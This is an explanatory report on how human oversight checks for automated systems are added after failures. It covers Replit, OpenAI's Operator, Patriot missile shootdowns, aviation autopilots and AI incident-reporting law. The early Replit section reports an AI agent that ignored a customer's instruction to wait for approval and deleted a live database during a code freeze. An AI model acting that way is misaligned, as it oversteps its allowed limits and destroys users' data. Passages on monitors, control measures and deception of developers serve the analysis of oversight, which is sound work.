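# How human oversight of automated systems gets added after failures

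## What a human confirmation step is, and when it counts as late

Human oversight of an automated system means the ways people approve, stop, watch or review what the system does. These systems include missile batteries, aircraft autopilots, content filters, chatbots and AI agents (language models that act through software tools as well as write text). Makers and operators have often deployed such systems with little human checking and added more after something went wrong. How often this has happened depends on what counts as a human check and what counts as adding one late.

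In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported three changes that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards. Replit would separate the development database, where the agent tries things out, from the production database, which holds live data. It would also improve its rollback tools and build a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss work with the agent without risk to the code.

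Separating the production database from the one used for preview and testing is not a human confirmation step, because the software blocks the agent's access to live data without anyone approving or watching what it does. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a single database had served all three purposes, so the agent could reach live data while it was building. Rollback is different because it lets a person reverse what the agent did. Replit apparently had this ability already, since Masad's statement, quoted by The Stack, mentions existing backups and a one-click restore.

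The planning mode is harder to classify. Replit (2025) introduced it in a change notice of September 5, 2025, as a way to ask questions, brainstorm and list tasks, which the agent then carries out in a separate "build mode." The user decides when to start building, which is a kind of approval, but it covers the whole list at once and applies only to users who choose to plan. Replit's *Development and production*, part of the company's current documentation, describes a clearer example of a confirmation step. When a user publishes an update that alters the database, the software flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

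### Four kinds of human check

A "human check" can be a confirmation step, an override, an attention check or an after-the-fact review. OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, had all four when it launched in January 2025.

A confirmation step is a point at which the system cannot go on until a person approves the action. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that Operator would seek approval before finalizing any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. An instruction to wait for approval is not a confirmation step if the software can ignore it. Replit's customer had instructed the agent not to proceed without approval, and it proceeded anyway.

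Operator is a borderline case by that standard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for the launch, describes asking for confirmation as something the company aimed to have the model do, and in OpenAI's tests the model asked in most but not all of the cases that called for it. Replit's approval at publishing is stricter because the publishing software itself holds the changes back. It seems reasonable to count both as confirmation steps, though trained behavior can fail where a software block would hold.

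An override is a person's power to stop or reverse an action that the system takes by itself. Operator's users, for example, can take control of the browser at any point. (OpenAI also uses "takeover" for when Operator hands over the browser so that the user can type a password, but that is a division of labor, not an override.) The lack of a usable override can be fatal. In 1994, an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the copilot engaged the autopilot's go-around mode by mistake, and the autopilot tried to climb while the pilots tried to land. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains that the autopilot's design at that time did not let pilots override it by pushing against the controls. The pilots could have disengaged the autopilot but did not realize that they needed to, and the crash killed 264 people.

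So a system can have an override that its operator can't use in practice. Olson, a US Air Force major, describes three ways a machine can limit a pilot's authority: it can physically block the pilot's input, its reasoning can be too complex for the pilot to judge in time, or it can be too awkward to reprogram. In one study Olson cites, pilots of highly automated aircraft attributed more than three quarters of their override problems to reprogramming rather than to taking manual control.

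An attention check is a device or rule that tests whether the supervising person is watching, such as the driver-facing camera in some cars. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator's "watch mode" pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, and the user can resume the task on returning. An attention check can establish that somebody is there, but not that they understand what is on the screen.

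After-the-fact review means that a person examines an action or decision once it has taken effect. OpenAI planned both automated and human review of how people used Operator, to find abuse and act against the users responsible, but only the human review counts as a human check. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would class this work as "oversight," which happens afterwards or at the level of policy and serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. They reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. Review cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent, and it prevents the next bad email only if somebody uses the finding to create a control.

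### Consent and exception

Aviation engineers call it management by consent when a machine proposes an action and waits for a person's approval, and management by exception when it acts on its own unless a person stops it. If the supervisor is distracted or overloaded and does nothing, the machine acts only under management by exception.

A confirmation step is the simplest form of management by consent. The Airbus A320, for instance, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the system acts unless a person overrides it. Attention checks mostly serve to keep an override usable, since a driver who is not looking at the road will not intervene in time. After-the-fact review fits neither scheme because the action is already over.

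The Patriot air defense system has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must respond to a query, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages targets without crew input. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of course slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes these modes under the heading of consent and exception. According to the slides, Patriot's shoot-downs of friendly aircraft in 2003 were believed to have happened in automatic mode, which is a weaker claim than an investigator's finding. The slides also show that a crew might choose this mode to save time, because one type of missile that crews faced had a flight time of three to four minutes, and verifying and identifying a target could take up to a minute of that.

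Time pressure affects pilots in the same way. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, most often for reasons of control. That preference shifted toward exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. The shift is sensible for less critical tasks. But Olson reports that coordination between people and automation breaks down mostly under high workload, under time pressure and in unfamiliar situations, so pilots become more willing to give up the confirmation step in some of the conditions where they are most likely to misread the machine. Automation had surprised 78.2 percent of the surveyed pilots at least once.

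When a person handles only the exceptions, it is hard to know when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed form of air traffic control in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and the controller would handle only the exceptions. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the new rules and had them resolve imagined incidents together. The controllers liked the idea of intervening early, but it was hard to justify because it slowed traffic, and hard to carry out because it added to their workload, and intervening late was no easier.

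The more popular phrase "human in the loop" blurs these distinctions. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to sharpen it with a device from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause and consult an outside source. Here the source is a person. They call a consultation a "real query" only if the person's answer can change what the program produces, and they do not count an emergency stop as a change of output. Three setups follow:

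- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries, and the person can only let the program continue or halt it.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In involved interaction the program and the person pass the work back and forth, with no fixed limit on the number of real queries.

Chiodo and colleagues use the example of a route planner. It can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or work out the trip with the driver from the start. A simple yes-or-no confirmation step belongs with the single route, in the same class as a stop button. It adds only a default to the stop button, which is that the system doesn't proceed if the person doesn't respond. Chiodo and colleagues still regard the power to halt as a crucial safety role.

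Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision may supply only "a veneer of human oversight." A check can therefore exist on a given date and be worth little. The date is still worth establishing, and it is easier to establish than the check's value.

### When a check counts as late

A check is late if it was added after a failure of the same system or product line. This report uses five labels, because a simple division into early and late would group a maker whom nobody had warned with one who had ignored a written recommendation, and would leave out checks that somebody had switched off.

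| Label | What happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Present from the start | The check was in place when people first used the system outside testing | A launch document or manual, dated to the release, that describes the check |
| Added late | The maker or operator installed the check after a failure of the same system or product line | A dated record of the failure, and a later change notice that introduces the check |
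| Warned but not adopted | Somebody recommended the check in writing before the failure, and the maker or operator installed it only afterwards | The recommendation itself, or an investigation report that dates it, and the change notice |
| Removed before the failure | The check existed once, and somebody dropped or loosened it before the failure | Proof that the check existed and proof of its removal, usually from an investigation report |
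| Added after somebody else's failure | A different system failed, and the maker or operator then installed the check on its own | A dated record of the other failure, and a statement that connects the two |

A check that someone recommended before the failure is also late in the plain sense, but it gets the narrower label because the recommendation shows that at least one person saw the need in time. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, does not count as a failure here, and a check that follows one needs a note that it followed a near miss.

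Operator's four checks clearly count as "present from the start," since OpenAI described them in documents that carry the launch date. Not all of them existed when development began. OpenAI's staff first tried the model with no safeguards, under instructions to step in before it caused real harm. The company added safeguards in response, then invited outside testers to get around them, and added more. Some of the checks therefore followed failures, but failures in testing don't make a check late. The date that matters is January 23, 2025, when Operator launched as a "research preview" for paying subscribers in the United States, because those subscribers were using it on real websites. A new name doesn't change that date. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025, and a check that first appeared there in response to a failure of Operator would be late.

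Showing that a check came late takes more proof, because one has to show that it was missing before. Replit's planning mode meets this test. After the deletion, Masad described the mode as still in development, according to Fortune's July 23 report, and Replit's notice dates its arrival about six weeks later. The evidence is weaker for the approval step at publishing. The current documentation shows that the step exists but not when it began. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that developers had to move changes into production by hand after the split, so a human step of some kind probably came in with the split.

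The Nagoya crash is hard to classify without an investigation report to hand. Olson's phrase "at that time" implies that the autopilot's design later changed, but not when it changed or whether anyone had called for the change before the crash. Without those facts, we can't tell whether the case counts as "added late" or "warned but not adopted." The Patriot raises a similar problem. A manual can prove that the system had a semi-automatic mode, but we need a record of the engagement to prove which mode the crew was using.

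All five labels describe the order of events, and only the last also requires a stated connection between the failure and the check. A company may add a check after a failure for reasons largely unrelated to it, such as a customer's request or an already planned release. The claim that the failure led to the check is fairly safe when a chief executive publicly links the two, as Masad did, but otherwise it needs separate evidence.

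### Fixes that are not human checks

Many changes made after a failure don't give anyone anything to approve, stop, watch or review. Replit's separated databases are one example. Operator has several more such safeguards. OpenAI trained it to decline banking transactions, blocked it from some websites, and set a second model to monitor it and pause the task if something looks suspicious. These may well prevent more harm than a confirmation step would, but counting them as human oversight would overstate how often people are put back in charge.

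Better sensing is another common remedy. After pilots had landed aircraft with the wheels still up, manufacturers fitted warnings that sounded when the throttle was pulled back with the gear retracted. Jets routinely descend at idle power, which set off false alarms until engineers added altitude as an input. Such a warning informs the pilot, but it doesn't wait for approval or test whether the pilot is paying attention. The Piper Aircraft Company instead gave its Arrow airplanes a device that lowered the gear automatically. The device worked, but it created a need for an override when pilots wanted to fly slowly at altitude with the gear up. The override was poor because pilots had to keep pressing a bypass switch when they needed both hands to fly.

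Whether a technical fix is enough depends largely on whether anyone can state the limit in advance. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for human supervision and which engineers control entirely through predefined limits. Software can likewise enforce a rule such as "The agent must never write to the live database," but a person has to check whether an email is the one the user meant to send. The two approaches can also support each other. While Replit ran everything on one database, trying a change meant making it on the live data. Separating the databases created a natural place for a user to approve changes before they went live.

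## How a failure leads to a new check

Seven things have to happen before a failure produces a working human check. Somebody notices the failure, traces it to the automated system, explains why it happened and recommends a change. A regulator or court then makes the change binding, or the maker adopts it voluntarily. Finally, somebody installs the check and tests it. After the Replit deletion, a customer noticed the failure and the company did nearly everything else. In many fields, different organizations handle different parts of the process, and it can stop at any step.

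### Where the process stops

Users, employees, journalists and automated monitors can all notice a failure. AI developers rely heavily on monitors that scan a model's inputs and outputs, but these miss many failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The figure is only a rough guide, because incidents in a cloud service need not involve a model doing harm. When harm is spread thinly over many people, the developer may be unable to see it, and detection depends on complaints from those affected. Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded. Aviation has long collected reports of them, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

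Tracing a failure to the system requires records, which may be held by a cloud provider, the model's developer and the company that built the application. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of AI agents may not preserve enough for an investigation. The evidence may also be gone by the time a company learns of an incident. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for makers of the most advanced AI models, has signatories keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong.

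How investigators explain a failure largely determines the remedy. Road safety experts long concentrated on preventing collisions through better roads and brakes, driver education and traffic rules. According to Lupo's *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (2023), this changed in the late 1960s, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Under the newer view, some crashes would happen anyway, which shifted responsibility toward manufacturers and favored seat belts and airbags. Lupo also warns that arguments over blame hinder prevention because they obscure how technical, human and organizational factors combined. At Nagoya, an investigator who attributed the crash only to the copilot's mistake would have had little reason to recommend a better override.

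A good explanation of a failure doesn't produce a change unless somebody has the job of recommending one. Under the Commission's code, the company itself proposes the remedy. The company's initial report covers what it has done or plans to do and what it recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come in a later report, so a company may choose a remedy before it has explained the failure.

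Adding a check can take years even when the rule is binding. In 2008 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, introduced a program to improve the language skills of pilots and air traffic controllers in response to the analysis of past incidents. Member states had until March 2011 to comply. Software makers can add checks much faster, as Replit did with its planning mode.

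Testing is probably the easiest step to skip. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures, and the final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. Signatories acknowledge elsewhere in the code that they should keep assessing whether their safeguards work, but they can close an incident without showing that the new safeguards work.

### Who can force a change

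An accident board, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, can investigate and recommend changes but can't order anyone to make them. Its findings may therefore go unused until another failure, which is one way a check ends up "warned but not adopted."

An aviation regulator can go further and ground a fleet, which costs airlines money every day until the manufacturer has a fix. Recall powers can put similar pressure on a carmaker, as in Tesla's 2023 recall over its Autopilot software. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out that several US agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the road safety regulator, already have recall and enforcement powers that cover AI-enabled products. These agencies need better information about where the risks arise, and many technology regulators are also short of staff and money. If that's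 right, regulators may leave a recall power unused because nobody noticed or explained the failure, and more power would not help much.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, gives one regulator, the Commission's AI Office, powers over much of the chain for some AI systems. These are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep its data, impose fines, and have a system withdrawn or recalled. It can also make a company's promises binding, and a company that receives an order must describe what it did to comply. But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce duties in the Act, and many of those don't apply yet.

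Advertisers can put pressure on a platform without any legal power, by withdrawing their money as soon as they dislike what appears beside their ads. They usually can't see inside the system, though, so they can make the platform act without knowing whether it did the right thing. Courts can order a change, or award damages that make inaction expensive. But somebody has to sue first, and a settlement may end the case before anyone explains the failure in public. Gailmard and colleagues mention lawsuits over denied insurance claims and dangerous chatbot conversations, and present incident reporting as an alternative to waiting for litigation.

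An AI company that decides for itself whether to add a check can act fastest, because it holds the logs, controls the software and needs nobody's permission. It can also do nothing, remove the check later, or announce a fix without showing outsiders that it works.

### Why disasters open the way for rules

Political scientists call a disaster that draws attention to a public problem a "focusing event." John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book about how issues reach a government's agenda. Kingdon argued that change becomes possible when officials are paying attention to a problem, a solution is available and the politics are favorable. The solution may have been available for years, which would explain why officials sometimes adopt a recommendation only after the failure it was meant to prevent.

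Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* made the idea easier to test. It examines the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defines a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden and relatively rare, and that causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. The word "potential" lets researchers identify such events without first checking whether policy changed, a step that would make the theory circular.

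The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 clearly fits the theory. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, credits the spill with breaking a long legislative deadlock and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

Many other disasters change little. School shootings attract enormous attention but don't often lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this partly to conflict, because on a bitterly contested issue each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the others. They also cite research finding that opportunities for change tend to come from accumulated experience with a problem, which can include the experience of neighboring jurisdictions, rather than from single events. The history of car safety seems to fit this finding, since 50,000 deaths a year is a steady toll rather than one crash.

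The theory explains attention better than it explains adoption. DeLeo and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how much power an event will have. They list suddenness, severity, how people frame the problem and the institutions in charge as factors. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can always explain a disaster that changed nothing by saying that one of these factors was missing. Lupo's history has a related weakness. Lupo starts from existing rules and traces them back to the incidents behind them, so the history can't show how many incidents led to no rule.

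The theory also fits sudden disasters better than slow ones. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and it wasn't confined to one place. The pandemic profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the news media, but as of their 2021 paper it had not produced robust lessons for similar hazards. A missile battery that shoots down a friendly aircraft looks like a classic focusing event. Many failures of content filters and chatbots are probably more like the pandemic, because the harm builds up over many small cases.

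Even a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned from the disaster. DeLeo and colleagues note that in many post-disaster laws, legislators give existing programs more money without examining whether those programs work.

### What the law counts as an incident

Legal definitions determine which failures a company has to report, and so which ones officials are likely to hear about. The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident," defined as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues observe that this definition covers only harm that has happened, not near misses.

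The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which covers developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, uses the term "critical safety incident." Three of the four kinds require harm:

- death or injury that results from unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
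- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model

The fourth is a model that uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is harmed, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

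Replit's database deletion would probably not meet either definition. Nobody was hurt, a general coding agent is unlikely to be a "high-risk" system under the EU Act, and SB 53's deception clause covers models that deceive their developers, not their users. So a failure can lead to new safeguards without entering the official process.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Applies in December 2026? |
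|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No, on the most natural reading |
| EU code of practice | Signatories that make the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, for signatories |
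| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, which covers incident reporting. The Omnibus, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms is in force, then postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as employment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products. The amended timetable doesn't mention Article 73, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting too. That makes sense because the postponed rules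 include the ones that define which systems are high-risk.

Even then, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Once the duty applies, national authorities will have to take appropriate measures within seven days of a report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

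The code of practice is voluntary, but makers of the most advanced models can follow it to meet their binding duties under the Act. The Omnibus left those duties largely unchanged. ComplexDiscovery reported in the summer of 2026 that the AI Office's full enforcement role was still on track to begin on August 2.

SB 53's duties are legally binding, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law therefore protects employees who report a company for breaking them. Members of the public can also report incidents. Such reports make incidents more likely to be noticed. The deadlines do little to help with that, because California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident (Mayer Brown, 2025), and the EU code's deadlines begin when a company learns that its model was involved.

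Other companies may learn little from the incident reports California receives, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Officials may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public will get only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but it also makes it harder for one company to add a check in response to another's failure.

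### Proposals for adverse-event reporting

Gailmard and colleagues want AI to have an adverse-event system like those in medicine and transportation, where a central body collects reports of harm and near misses. Governments built the early mandatory systems in response to public health crises, so reporting in that field was itself added after failures.

The designer of a reporting system has to decide which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and how soon, who sees it, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for everything else. They worry that a broad or vague duty to report would discourage participation or overwhelm officials with poor data. SB 53 resembles the mandatory half of this proposal. It lacks the voluntary half, where a case like Replit's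 would belong, because its public reporting channel is also only for critical safety incidents.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more capacity to respond to AI incidents and for a center to share information about AI security threats. Gailmard and colleagues consider this a positive first step but not a full reporting system.

Sidhu and colleagues focus on consistency, and propose monitoring guidelines and a common reporting template. They don't specify how to count a failure that recurs, or one that a single model repeats across many deployments. A database could record a thousand similar chatbot failures as one incident or as a thousand. The choice could matter a great deal if new rules usually result from accumulated experience more than from any single event.

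## Weapons that identify and engage targets automatically

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. US Patriot units fired on eleven targets during the campaign. The other nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, so friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of the engagements. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this rate led the general in charge of the Army's air defense center to ask for a study of how the Patriot crews had performed.

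John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on that study and had been involved with Patriot since the late 1970s. Much of the public detail about the case comes from Hawley, who had argued against the automatic mode a decade before the war and so is not a neutral witness. But an Army board of inquiry made similar criticisms of the crews' training, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about operator control.

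### How Patriot came to fire on its own

In its automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* learning from one of the contractor's engineers that they had adapted this mode's firing logic from Safeguard, the first operational US defense against ballistic missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace, where software is much more likely to misidentify objects.

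Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in January 1984 supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because its rules handled ambiguous situations poorly. The Army originally instructed units not to use it. That left the semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorize each shot.

This caution faded when the Army began using Patriot against ballistic missiles. Upgrades that began in 1988 gave the system a limited ability to hit short-range ones, and crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. These engagements were too fast and complex for a person to take part in directly, so the crews switched to automatic. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but nothing worse happened, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the system. It then assigned less experienced crews to Patriot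 and gave them less training. According to Hawley, the culture that developed emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what research about people and automation implied for air defense. Hawley also warned the developers of the system and its training to be careful with the automatic mode, but they did not heed the warning. After the war, a member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened. A series of operational tests also showed that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully fix this, and little information about it reached the crews, who still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

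### The two shootdowns

In 2003, Patriot was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. These limits did not protect friendly aircraft that the software misidentified as missiles. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense.

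The crew had less than ten seconds to decide. A Brookings article excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* dates the shot to March 22, two days into the invasion, and describes soldiers acting on a recommendation. If that is right, someone approved the shot, but they had almost no time to question the label on the screen, and their training had discouraged them from questioning it.

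Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so units improvised what was in effect a new confirmation step during the war. They kept their launchers in standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

It failed within days, on April 2, when radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

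In the AI Incident Database's account, by contrast, an operator approved the shot. The two accounts may describe the same act, because the director's order did release the weapon. Hawley's version is more detailed and more useful because it explains how a person could release the weapon without deciding to shoot. The order that allowed the system to fire was also the ordinary order for getting ready. A confirmation step can only work if the person confirming knows what the order will do.

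People had a part in both shots, so Patriot had some human check in 2003. But neither shot meets the standard for "positive human control" in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), which requires that the decision to fire come from conscious problem solving and not from uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation.

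Patriot operators could also override the system by aborting a missile in flight. The Army's board of inquiry thought the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The general who requested the laboratory's study asked in an email how a crew could stay vigilant through almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

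### What the investigators asked for

In the published summary of its classified report, the Defense Science Board (2005) identifies three shortfalls, only one of which concerns the operators' authority.

Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design. But in 30 days of war, Patriot faced 9 ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the board rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board asked for a protocol that gave operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it.

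The 18 percent is a share of only eleven engagements, so one more mistaken engagement would have raised it to 25 percent. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The 18 percent is the better guide to how far a crew should trust the system once it reports a target, while the rate per sortie is the better guide to the danger to pilots. Both figures are compatible with software that is nearly always right, because over that many flights even a very rare error will eventually kill somebody.

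The board also criticized Mode IV, the system friendly aircraft use to identify themselves electronically. It performed very poorly, a weakness already seen in many training exercises. The board wrote that it "remains puzzled" as to why the problem never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

A Patriot battery could also be very much alone. The links that should have let it compare its radar picture with those of other systems were weak or missing, and in some cases even the connection to its own battalion was poor. (In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after taking it for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt.)

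These technical faults limit what a confirmation step could have achieved. An operator who must approve each shot but sees only the system's mistaken label has little reason to refuse. Giving operators more authority helps mainly when they also have a second source of information and time to use it. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so it is uncertain whether a stricter approval rule alone would have saved either aircraft.

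### What the Army changed

The first change came from the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units. After the F/A-18 shootdown, it took away their authority to fire even in self-defense. They could now engage only with its specific authorization, a strict confirmation step. Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign, but there were no more ballistic missiles either. That was lucky, because such missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

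The Army's announcement of its findings, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, opened with the nine missiles that Patriot intercepted. The fixes it described in most detail were a satellite radio link between battalions and higher headquarters, and software to better classify and identify aircraft. Both address complaints that the Defense Science Board also made. Neither gives operators anything new to approve, although the radio link could help a crew reach someone with more information.

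Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a clearer human check that was added later, a feature called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as keeping the launchers in standby, without the drawbacks of that improvised measure. Hawley ties the feature to the shootdowns, and of the changes made, it most directly fits the pattern of a failure followed by a new confirmation step.

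| Check on Patriot | When it applied | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance against using the automatic mode | From 1984, until the Army came to rely on that mode after 1991 | Removed before the failure |
| Launchers kept in standby | Between the two shootdowns in 2003 | Added late |
| Air Force authorization for each shot | After the second shootdown | Added late |
| Weapon Safe | After the war, and by 2011 at the latest | Added late |

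The label in the first row is the most important but has the weakest evidence, because it depends on Hawley's memory of the guidance. If he remembers correctly, the Army originally required a person's consent before Patriot fired and loosened that requirement when a faster target appeared, so it did not discover the need for consent in 2003. Weapon Safe could arguably count as "warned but not adopted" because of the 1992 paper, but predicting a failure is different from recommending a particular check, and Hawley reports urging caution rather than proposing a consent feature.

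The Army also tried to help crews make better-informed decisions. It tested a new battalion-level control center, the Fire Coordination Center, after concluding that two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves. Trainees learned to check how the system had classified a target and practiced on incidents like those of 2003. The results were mixed. Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. By 2017, training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

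Adding the consent feature was relatively easy because it required a change to the system's controls. Making that consent informed required the Army to change how it trains and assigns people, and those reforms largely stalled. This matters partly because people tend to trust automation too much. According to Hawley, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Hawley accepts that a highly automated mode is the right choice when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators could be overwhelmed. In Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so waiting for operators to approve each shot would probably have done little harm. The mistake was to use a setting designed for a different kind of war.

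### Lessons that did not travel

The Army could have learned about Patriot's problems of operator control and expertise from accidents outside the Army. Hawley writes that similar problems were apparent in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and in 1988, when the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Researchers who study how people work with machines discussed both cases widely, but Hawley's team found no mention of either in about 20 years of the Army's assessments of how soldiers worked with Patriot.

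On this evidence, the Vincennes did not lead to a late check, but it was a missed opportunity for one "added after somebody else's failure." The Army and the Navy both ran highly automated air defenses under the same department, yet the Army did not learn from the Navy's experience. Hawley blames everyone involved, including the Army's human-factors specialists, who kept assessing Patriot as though people still operated it by hand. When tests revealed problems with operators, officials tended to classify them as training issues to fix later, and then mostly did not fix them.

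A better control room gives people more information, but they can still misread it under pressure. Hawley describes the Army's Fire Coordination Center as similar in concept to the combat information center on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, which included the Vincennes.

Congress once required a human decision to fire a type of weapon that nobody had built yet. A law from the late 1980s, which Hawley quotes, covered strategic defenses that would hit enemy missiles early in their flight. It barred federal agencies from developing command systems that would let these defenses open fire without "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority."

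Hawley treats this law as the model for a broader requirement that weapons such as Patriot stay under positive human control, and thinks this early requirement had little effect. Nobody in authority had defined it clearly, so developers and commanders could say they met it as long as somebody was sitting at the console.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its general policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator," according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

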